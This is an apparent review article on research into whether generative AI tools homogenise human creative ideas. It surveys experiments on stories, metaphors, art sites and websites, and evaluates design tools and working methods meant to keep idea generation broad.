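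An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger effect. It estimated that AI reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.33. But this estimate comes from only six experiments in four studies, and their results varied widely. Without the most extreme result, the estimate falls to 0.66. One of the four studies also appears to have compared people's stories with stories that 60 models wrote on their own, rather than comparing people working with and without AI.

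Holzner and colleagues left a large experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues out of this estimate, although its title, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, mentions diversity. In that experiment, 844 participants listed uses for everyday objects, and the AI ideas came from GPT-3.5. The six included experiments had 1,017 participants in total, so adding this one could have changed the estimate considerably. The newer figure of 0.334 is more trustworthy because it draws on many more studies.

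### Stories that start with GPT-4's ideas

Much of this research builds on an experiment in Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults on a randomly assigned topic. About a third worked alone. Another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Nearly 90% of those who could ask for an idea did so at least once.

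Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories by writers who could get one AI idea scored 5% higher for novelty than those by people who worked alone, and stories by writers who could get five scored 8% higher. Both groups' stories also scored higher for usefulness, or roughly how publishable they were. Writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test gained the most.

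Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to measure how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. On a scale up to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points for writers who could get one idea from AI and by 0.72 points for those who could get five. Scores in the group without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 11% and 9% of that range. The range is an imperfect measure, though, because it depends entirely on two stories, the most typical and the least typical.

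Letting writers ask for more ideas made little difference to how similar their stories were. Writers who were allowed more ideas asked for about two and a half on average. If GPT-4 tends to propose similar plots, a few more ideas won't add much variety.

The researchers also checked how closely people followed the AI. Stories written without it had an average similarity of 83 to a randomly chosen GPT-4 idea on the same topic. Stories by writers who used the AI were about four points more similar to the first idea it gave them. Doshi and Hauser conclude that people anchored on that idea, which would be a form of fixation. But the stories may also have moved towards GPT-4's plots and style in general. Comparing each story with ideas that GPT-4 gave to other writers would separate the two explanations.

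Because each person wrote only one story, the experiment can't show whether individual writers also explored less.

### From fixation to homogenisation

A simple calculation shows how fixation and homogenisation are connected. Let *h* be the chance that two people have the same idea when neither uses AI. Let *a* be the chance that someone follows the suggestion they get, and *s* the chance that two people get the same suggestion. If an AI's suggestion is as likely to match someone's own idea as another person's idea would be, then:

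**Chance that two people's ideas match = h + a² × (s − h)**

The *a* is squared because AI creates extra matches only when both people follow it. In the invented numbers below, two people without AI have the same idea 5% of the time.

| | Chance of following the AI | Chance that two suggestions match | Chance that two people's ideas match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak fixation, repetitive suggestions | 40% | 20% | 7.4% |
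| Strong fixation, repetitive suggestions | 80% | 20% | 14.6% |
| Strong fixation, suggestions as varied as people's ideas | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Strong fixation, suggestions more varied than people's ideas | 80% | 2% | 3.1% |

Doubling the chance that people follow repetitive suggestions quadruples the increase in matching ideas between people, from 2.4 to 9.6 percentage points. But if the suggestions are more varied than people's own ideas, stronger fixation on them makes the group's ideas more diverse.

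Language models' suggestions are usually more repetitive than people's own ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than people's ideas in all four studies it compared. People who write their own prompts may get more varied suggestions than these comparisons indicate, but they often choose the same words, as participants in the chatbot-avatar experiment did with "robot".

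The metaphor experiment by Dong and Yakura shows how much depends on what people rely on the AI for. About half of its writers were not native English speakers. The table shows how close their metaphors were to the average of their group, with higher numbers meaning that the metaphors were more alike:

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
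| AI suggested only explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Similarity rose clearly only when the AI supplied the metaphors. Without AI, non-native speakers contributed more varied metaphors than native speakers, perhaps because they drew on expressions from 34 other languages. With AI suggestions, this gap shrank from 0.024 to 0.006. Dong and Yakura say the suggestions erased the non-native speakers' advantage, but a direct test of whether AI had changed the gap was inconclusive.

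If the advantage disappears, diverse teams could lose more from AI than uniform ones. In the calculation, people with varied backgrounds have a low *h*, so the same repetitive suggestions add more matches among them than among similar people.

People can also adopt an AI's way of expressing things without adopting its ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines 61,565 programs submitted to competitions on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, between 2019 and mid-2026. It concludes that common AI tools may standardise how people write and assemble their solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies they pursue. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose the reverse for college application essays, where they suggest AI makes the wording more varied but the ideas more alike. Both could be right, since applicants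 need their essays to stand out, whereas programs only have to run. A study that measures only wording or only ideas can easily miss a change in the other.

Working with AI doesn't always make a group's ideas less diverse. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups made up of people and AI agents performed best while keeping their guesses highly diverse. People and agents both changed their strategies when they worked together, whereas in the calculation, people either follow a suggestion or ignore it.

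### Would stronger fixation on images make work more alike?

Pictures could cause more fixation than text without making different people's work more alike. Suppose people follow pictures 80% of the time and text 40% of the time, but the pictures are as varied as people's own ideas while the text is repetitive. By the calculation above, only the text would make people's ideas more alike.

Image generators might produce this kind of variety in details. Two people who type "a friendly chair for a child" will get different pictures, so each may fixate on details the other never saw. One may copy a bear's ears and the other a wooden seat shaped like a leaf.

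The pictures could still share a subject and a style. If most of them show a small, brightly coloured plastic chair with an animal's face, people may design chairs like that, even if they copy different details, such as the ears. Pictures might therefore make people's work more alike in general concept but not in detail, and a study's result would depend on which of the two it measured.

The pooled evidence does little to settle this question. De Rooij and Biskjaer mostly reviewed studies of text tools, and all four studies behind the diversity estimate by Holzner and colleagues used text. The drawing experiment by Liu and colleagues could offer a more direct test. Researchers could use its image vectors to check whether different people's second drawings were more alike after seeing AI pictures or after reading AI sentences.

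### Artists who adopted image generators

The largest studies of image generators follow artists over time instead of assigning tools at random. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, examined more than four million works by about 53,000 artists on a large art-sharing site. About 5,800 of the artists had started using image generators. The researchers compared these artists' work before and after they started with the work of artists who hadn't adopted AI.

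Adopters posted about seven more works than expected in the month they started and fifteen more in the next month. By the sixth month, the share of views that led someone to mark their work as a favourite had also risen, from 2% to 3%.

Zhou and Lee measured novelty by how far apart works were in content (what they show) and in visual style:

| Change after adopting AI | Average novelty | Highest novelty |
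|---|---|---|
| Content | Fell | Rose, but only marginally significant |
| Visual style | Fell | Fell |

After people adopted image generators, their pictures became more alike on average, although the most unusual subjects became more unusual. The loss of visual novelty is weak evidence of fixation, because the generator drew the pictures. When thousands of people use the same few models, the models' styles will appear in their work even if their own ideas haven't changed.

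A picture's subject is closer to the artist's idea, but the fall in average content novelty is also hard to interpret. An artist who posts fifteen more pictures in a month may be posting variations on a single idea. That would make the average picture more similar to the others even if different artists' ideas differed as much as before.

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) address part of this problem in a later study, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, which followed 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023. To keep the generators' visual styles out of the comparison, they described each picture's subject in words and compared the descriptions. They then looked for works at the frontier. If every picture were a point on a map of possible subjects, the frontier works would be the ones touching a rubber band stretched around all the points.

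After Midjourney came out in February 2022, artists who used AI contributed about 2% more frontier works, or pictures with unusual subjects, than similar artists who didn't. They did so by making more pictures, although each picture became less likely to have an unusual subject. If they had made only as many pictures as the other artists, they would have contributed about 2% fewer frontier works.

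The frontier also came to include work by more people. Among artists who later used AI, the top tenth of contributors made almost 35% of the group's frontier works before image generators arrived, and about 23% by the end of 2023. Among artists who didn't use AI, the top tenth's share stayed above 30%.

These results don't rule out homogenisation, because the measure only captures the outer edge of the range of images. A few unusual images can widen that range while thousands of others become more alike, which would fit the earlier finding that average novelty fell while the highest novelty rose. Many artists on this site are also hobbyists, and they chose for themselves whether to use AI. Zhou and colleagues matched AI users and non-users on characteristics such as past output, but they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could remain.

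### Remixes and websites

People also see one another's AI images, so their work can converge even if the generator gives each person different images. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied "remix parties" on Artbreeder, a site where people use AI to combine and alter images. Each party starts with one image, and anyone can remix it or any later entry. The data cover 130,882 images from 368 parties between April 2024 and May 2025.

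The changes became smaller as remixing went on. The average distance between an image and the images it came from was 0.45 for the first remixes and 0.30 after 13 or more steps. Later in a party, the share of close-up portraits of women rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the share of landscapes and architecture fell by 5.1 points. The images drifted towards the site's dominant style, though it is less clear that those within a party became more alike overall.

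This looks like fixation spreading from one user to the next, but it could also be because the site told users to keep some aspect of the original, or because many of them like portraits. Youngblood and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of users' choices from that of the models' tendencies, and their study had no comparison group that remixed images without AI.

Websites may be another case of people's work converging without anyone being fixated on an example. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) analysed 73 sites that graduate students built for 73 different businesses, mostly by typing requests to the AI tool Lovable. The grading criteria rewarded original designs that avoided a "generic AI" look. Even so, one way of grouping the homepages put 64 of them into six visual styles. The most common style, a large banner above a grid of uniform cards, appeared on sites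 for IT firms and for a barber. About half the sites used the same typeface, Inter.

Other reasonable settings for the grouping gave three to twelve styles, so six isn't a firm number. The researchers also estimate that the sites had about 12 distinct designs for about 22 distinct kinds of business, and conclude that the designs were much less varied than the businesses. But these numbers aren't comparable, because websites can be partly alike, while businesses were counted only as being in the same category or not. The study also has no sites built without AI for comparison, and earlier research found that websites had been growing more alike since 2007.

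The proposed cause is plausible, though. If a student doesn't specify a typeface or layout, the tool has to supply one, just as an image generator has to supply a colour for a chair. Students with quite different ideas about their businesses may therefore have ended up with the same defaults. In nine recorded sessions, originality came up in only 3.4% of the 440 spoken judgments that an AI system identified. Students who felt more in control of the process didn't have more distinctive sites.

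### Better individually, more alike as a group

De Rooij and Biskjaer describe homogenisation as a reorganisation of creative diversity, not a loss of creativity. In their view, each person's work can improve while different people's work becomes more alike. The evidence supports at least the claim that individual work can improve. In the other meta-analysis, Holzner and colleagues found that people who worked with AI produced more creative work than people without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. They found a clear benefit for laypeople but none for people from academia or business.

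Calling this a reorganisation also suggests that diversity increases somewhere else, which is harder to show. The best candidate for such an increase is the art site, where more people contributed unusual subjects after image generators arrived. For text, a small average loss of diversity remains, and nobody has shown that a gain elsewhere makes up for it.

How much the loss of variety matters depends on what the ideas are for. A shop owner who wants one good advertisement benefits from higher average quality and may not care that another shop has a similar one. A company that collects a hundred proposals to develop one needs the best to be excellent, and it gains little from a hundred decent versions of the same proposal.

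AI may help least with those best ideas. In the metaphor experiment, AI suggestions raised native speakers' ratings for novelty and surprise by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 points near the top. For non-native speakers, only the lowest ratings rose. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI raises the floor but not the ceiling. That fits the results for non-native speakers, but native speakers' ratings also rose near the top.

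The benefit to each person may also shrink as more people use the same tools. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories. Their raters read only six stories each, from writers with and without AI, so they had little chance to notice recurring plots. Someone who read a hundred stories that began with GPT-4's ideas might find them less novel.

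## Which ways of working keep the search for ideas wide?

People can try to reduce fixation by changing when they consult the AI, whether they type or draw, the order in which they work, and what kind of suggestions they ask for. Researchers have built tools around all of these changes. In many of their tests, they only ask users whether they liked the tool or felt inspired, which is weak evidence of how widely the users searched.

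### Thinking before asking

The easiest remedy is to think alone first. In *Timing Matters*, people listed arguments for health claims, such as the claim that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 immediately, and the rest could open it only after saving three ideas of their own. Waiting reduced the overlap with the model's ideas. But judging from the published statistics, the people who waited had, if anything, slightly less diverse ideas of their own. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance.

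Some of the lower overlap follows from the rule itself, since these people wrote at least three ideas before they saw any suggestions. Waiting therefore preserved the ideas people already had but didn't clearly help them find other kinds. It also preserved their confidence in their own creativity. People who started with GPT-4 rated their creativity at 5.1 out of 7 before the task and 4.6 after it, while the ratings of those who waited hardly changed. One person who started with the model felt "there is no point in putting in the thought, time, or work".

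In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) asked 196 students to improve a product. Some worked alone, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and some had to think of their own ideas before using ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. The students who used ChatGPT freely had the most creative solutions. But when everyone then invented a product without AI, the students who had thought first did best, and those who had used ChatGPT freely did no better than those who had worked alone.

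Thinking before using ChatGPT may be a better choice for someone who wants to stay good at having ideas than for someone who needs one good idea today, for whom it may be a poor choice. This result is about creativity, though, not how many kinds of idea people had. The guidance covered how to use ChatGPT as well as when, so timing may not fully explain the result.

*Timing Matters* had no group without AI, so it is hard to tell whether waiting removes the model's effect or only reduces it. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) can address this for teams, because it compares the rated creativity of teams that have AI at different times and includes 29 teams of three that never have it.

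Another option is to bring in AI only when people get stuck. Govers and Šćepanović (2026) recommend this in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, after five workshops in which 28 people helped design AI support for team brainstorming. They also recommend that AI give hints early on, not solutions. Both recommendations are based on what the teams valued, including coming up with ideas themselves, and not on a comparison of how widely teams searched.

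The advice about hints fits poorly with the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which general strategies narrowed people's ideas but finished ideas did not. Waiting until people are stuck seems more sensible, but somebody has to notice that they are, and a designer who has drawn five robots may feel productive rather than stuck.

### Sketches instead of prompts

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues built a tool called SketchifAI to make people draw before they see an AI image. Nine design students invented mascots for apps in three 20-minute sessions. In one session they typed prompts, in another they sketched, and in the third they sketched and added short descriptive tags. In both sketching sessions, a hidden prompt directed the image generator (Stable Diffusion v1.5) to return a rough coloured-pencil drawing with new details. When one student drew a snail, the generator turned its shell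 into a horn and its body into a cross between a tortoise and a bird.

The students drew their final ideas on paper. Two experts, who didn't know which session each drawing came from, sorted them into kinds, so this study did measure breadth. The scores for variety and originality are estimates from the researchers' statistical models:

| | Typed prompts | Sketches | Sketches and tags |
|---|---|---|---|
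| Ideas from all nine students | 55 | 68 | 54 |
| Variety | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Originality | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Students drew about a quarter more ideas when they prompted with sketches, and the researchers put the chance of a real increase at 74%. The extra drawings showed no sign of covering more kinds of idea, so some may have been variations. The clearest difference is a small drop in originality with tags, which has a 94% chance of being real. The drop of 0.06 means that an average of about 0.5 more of the eight other students had the same kind of idea. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suspect that combining a drawing with a description constrained the generator too much.

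The students preferred typing. They rated sketching as less enjoyable and worse for exploration, even though they had more ideas when sketching. If the researchers had collected only opinions, typing would have seemed better for exploration.

Part of the dislike came from the rough images. Nobody had told the students that the roughness was deliberate, and some took it for a technical fault. Others had a picture in mind and kept generating until the AI matched it. They were using the tool to confirm an idea, and making the images rougher would not lead them to search for new ones.

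The study is often relevant to the question of fidelity but can't answer it, because no version of the tool always returned polished images. The hidden prompt applied only to the sketch versions, so the difference between typing and sketching may come partly from the style of the pictures.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues point out that research on other sketching tools mostly measures what users think of them. In a 12-person test of *Inkspire*, for example, people reported more inspiration and satisfaction than with a standard sketch-to-image model. The SketchifAI results show that such reports can be a poor guide to the ideas people produce.

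Sketching also doesn't guarantee that the person stays in charge of the idea. In *A Taxonomy of Human-MLLM Interaction in Early-Stage Sketch-Based Design Ideation*, Shi and Choo (2026) gave 12 people with some design training 30 minutes to come up with as many toaster ideas as possible, using a drawing canvas and a chatbot that could take in and return both words and pictures. On average, person and AI developed 35% of the ideas together, the AI led on 31%, the person led on 29%, and only 6% involved no AI.

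One participant drew toasters shaped like a bear and a fish and asked the AI to render them. The pictures kept the outlines and added realistic materials, without changing the idea or offering an alternative. Another participant described a toaster that fires its toast like a rocket and left its appearance to the AI. A third went back to drawing by hand after the AI repeatedly got a conveyor belt wrong. "Sketching with AI" therefore covers very different ways of working. Shi and Choo did not compare how varied the toasters were, and a single researcher decided who had led on each.

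### Choosing an idea before making a picture

HAICo, the system in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, changes the order of work by having users pick an idea before it makes a full image. It starts in a divergent mode, where it shows a grid of idea cards, each with a title, a small picture and a short description. For a poster that encourages students to put down their phones, one card proposed the "interrupting cow" from the well-known joke. Users can ask for more cards, edit them or write their own before picking one.

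The convergent mode is for improving that image. The user types a change, such as giving the students in the background something more fun to do, and HAICo breaks it into separate choices with several options each. For instance, the cow could be a mascot, a coach or a tour guide. Users can return to the cards at any point without losing their work.

In a test of HAICo, 24 people, mostly from computer science, each made one set of posters with it and another with ChatGPT. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same image models, and the order of use varied.

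| Average | ChatGPT | HAICo |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas each person tried as images | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Distance between a person's final posters | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Novelty of the posters, out of 5 | 2.41 | 3.22 |
| Requests for changes per idea | 2.94 | 1.56 |

All four differences were reliable, but usefulness and the number of final posters did not clearly differ. This is better evidence than most tools have, because the researchers counted the ideas people tried and compared the posters with one another. People spent less effort adjusting each idea and tried almost one more idea.

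It is unclear how much of HAICo's benefit came from separating the two modes, because two other features may also have helped. HAICo had a stronger prompt, with instructions for GPT-5 to draw on distant subjects such as mythology and internet culture. In a separate test without users, that prompt produced more varied ideas than a request to be creative and diverse. HAICo's tabs also let people look at other ideas while they waited for an image.

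The extra range may also come more from the model than from the person. Two participants said they felt like curators of the system's ideas. Someone who picks three unrelated cards has considered three kinds of idea, which is enough if they only want a poster, but they haven't necessarily become less dependent on suggestions. Different users could also still end up with similar posters, since all the cards come from the same model. The researchers didn't check for this, because they compared posters only within each person's set.

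One part of the method, asking for ideas before asking for an image, needs no special software. A few people who had used HAICo first went on to do this with ChatGPT.

### More varied suggestions

DesignAID offers a similar choice. One mode illustrates the user's own words, and the other first finds ideas that are related but different in meaning, then illustrates those. In *A generative AI tool to inspire creative workers*, an article from MIT's business school, Eastwood reports that designers with a clear vision preferred the first mode, while less experienced designers or those without a clear vision preferred the second. But the 87 designers rated the tool more valuable for making images than for its diverse ideas.

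*Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gets variety from simulated audiences instead. The FocusGen system has 1,000 invented people, each with characteristics drawn from census data and a life story written by a language model. A designer picks a group of them and asks what they would like in a bedroom, for example. The model answers in character for each person, generates a matching picture, and revises it up to five times.

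Sets of nine pictures from nine such characters were more varied than sets made with a generic assistant. The average distance between pictures rose from 0.12 to 0.19, and for interior design it almost tripled, from 0.05 to 0.14. Twenty people who compared the sets by eye also tended to find the characters' sets more diverse. The characters' descriptions also gave the model much longer and more varied prompts, which may explain the difference rather than the characters themselves.

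FocusGen takes only one picture from each character. This is probably wise, because ordinary personas narrowed the ideas within each session in tests by Deng and colleagues. Asking a character one open question about its most important preferences led to more varied pictures than asking a list of questions about colours, lighting and furniture. Real people who answered the same open question still produced more variety than the simulated characters (0.26 against 0.19).

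Sixteen professional designers then tried FocusGen, and several found ideas they would not have had otherwise, such as a caffeine molecule on the poster for a coffee festival. The study did not fairly compare FocusGen with their usual tools, so the evidence on whether it widened their range of ideas is only anecdotal. Two designers saw robot mascots for a beauty fair only after they changed the gender of the simulated audience, so this new idea may have come from a stereotype in the model.

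One brand designer felt more confident after the characters produced concepts like his own. But a model may produce a similar concept because the idea is good or only because it is common.

*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a tool meant to show users which ideas are common. It sends a language model the same question 12 times, places the answers on a map and colours the crowded area yellow. Users can then move a slider to make the model write something further from that area. The tool penalises phrases that recur in the 12 answers and favours words to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small one does. For creative writing, the strong setting almost doubled the distance from the typical answer, from 0.27 to 0.50.

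These distances come from embeddings, so they may partly reflect new wording for old ideas. The 16 people who tested the tool rated finished texts but didn't write any, so its effect on their own ideas is unknown. The tool's map was meant to steer people away from common ideas, which it showed in yellow. Before hearing an explanation, only four people understood the color, and six thought it marked the best answers, so the map could have steered them toward common ideas instead.

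A model can also make its suggestions more varied before anyone sees them. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produce sets of 150 slogans, short stories or uses for objects. In the most efficient method, the model named five broad directions and then wrote 30 answers in each, following an instruction to make them stand out from other likely answers. This raised the average distance between answers by 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the model, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for the instruction alone.

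The gain appeared early, which is useful because few people will read 150 suggestions. On average, about seven answers from this method were as well spread across themes as 150 ordinary ones. Automatic quality scores didn't fall. However, nobody used the suggestions, and a varied list helps only if readers don't settle on the first item.

### One session for a vague brief

Suppose a town asks a designer for "something that gets people into the main square in winter". The session below combines several of these remedies. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the support for its steps is uneven:

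| Step | Best evidence for it | Effect on the range of people's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Write down your own ideas | Less overlap with the model's ideas | Measured, with no detectable gain |
| Ask for broad directions in words | More varied output from the models | Measured for similar kinds of text, which narrowed it |
| Compare several rough images | More ideas when students prompted with sketches | Measured for sketching, inconclusive; rough and polished images not compared |
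| Refine one idea | The test of HAICo | Wider, but only measured for the whole system |

The designer spends the first ten minutes alone, listing fire pits, heated benches, a soup stall and a skating rink. The designer then takes a minute to sort the list and sees that three of the four ideas are ways to keep people warm. Without noticing this, the designer would probably put the word "warm" in the next prompt and get back more fire pits.

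Next, the designer gives a language model the list and asks for five directions that differ from what is on it, but no designs. The directions might include "use the cold", "use the dark" or "move something here that people already need". The designer then tries to think of two ideas for each, such as an ice wall that schoolchildren extend every week, an evening when the street lamps go out for stargazing, and a cabin for returning library books.

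Asking the AI for a working principle, such as "use the dark", is the riskiest step. AI sentences moved people further from their first drawings than AI images did, but those sentences were specific suggestions. In other experiments, general strategies and bare working principles narrowed people's ideas. If the principle leads nowhere after a few minutes, the designer should ask for a situation instead, such as a parent with twenty minutes to wait for a bus. Pictures of places helped design students in an earlier experiment. The designer could also have the model ask a question, though in the experiments by Maier and colleagues questions worked better than suggestions in only one of two tasks.

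In the third step, the designer picks three ideas of different kinds, sketches each quickly, and uses an image generator to make a rough version. Each idea needs its own prompt, since several images from one prompt are likely to share a subject. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which designers who developed alternatives side by side produced more divergent results than those who refined one at a time. Writing the purpose under each picture also helps, because the groups in the Japanese museum workshops tended to lose sight of it once they had an image to discuss.

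The stargazing picture might show a crowd standing with their heads tilted back, which suggests reclining seats. It might also include a telescope the designer didn't ask for. The designer can add what the picture suggests to the list of ideas instead of letting it replace the first one.

The designer waits until then to choose one idea and ask for detailed pictures. At this stage, a short written scene may be more useful than another image, as the experiment on crowded trains found for more mature ideas. A scene in which a wheelchair user arrives after the lamps have gone out would show that the path needs low red lights. If the town then refuses to switch off its street lamps, the designer can still go back to the ice wall or the library cabin.
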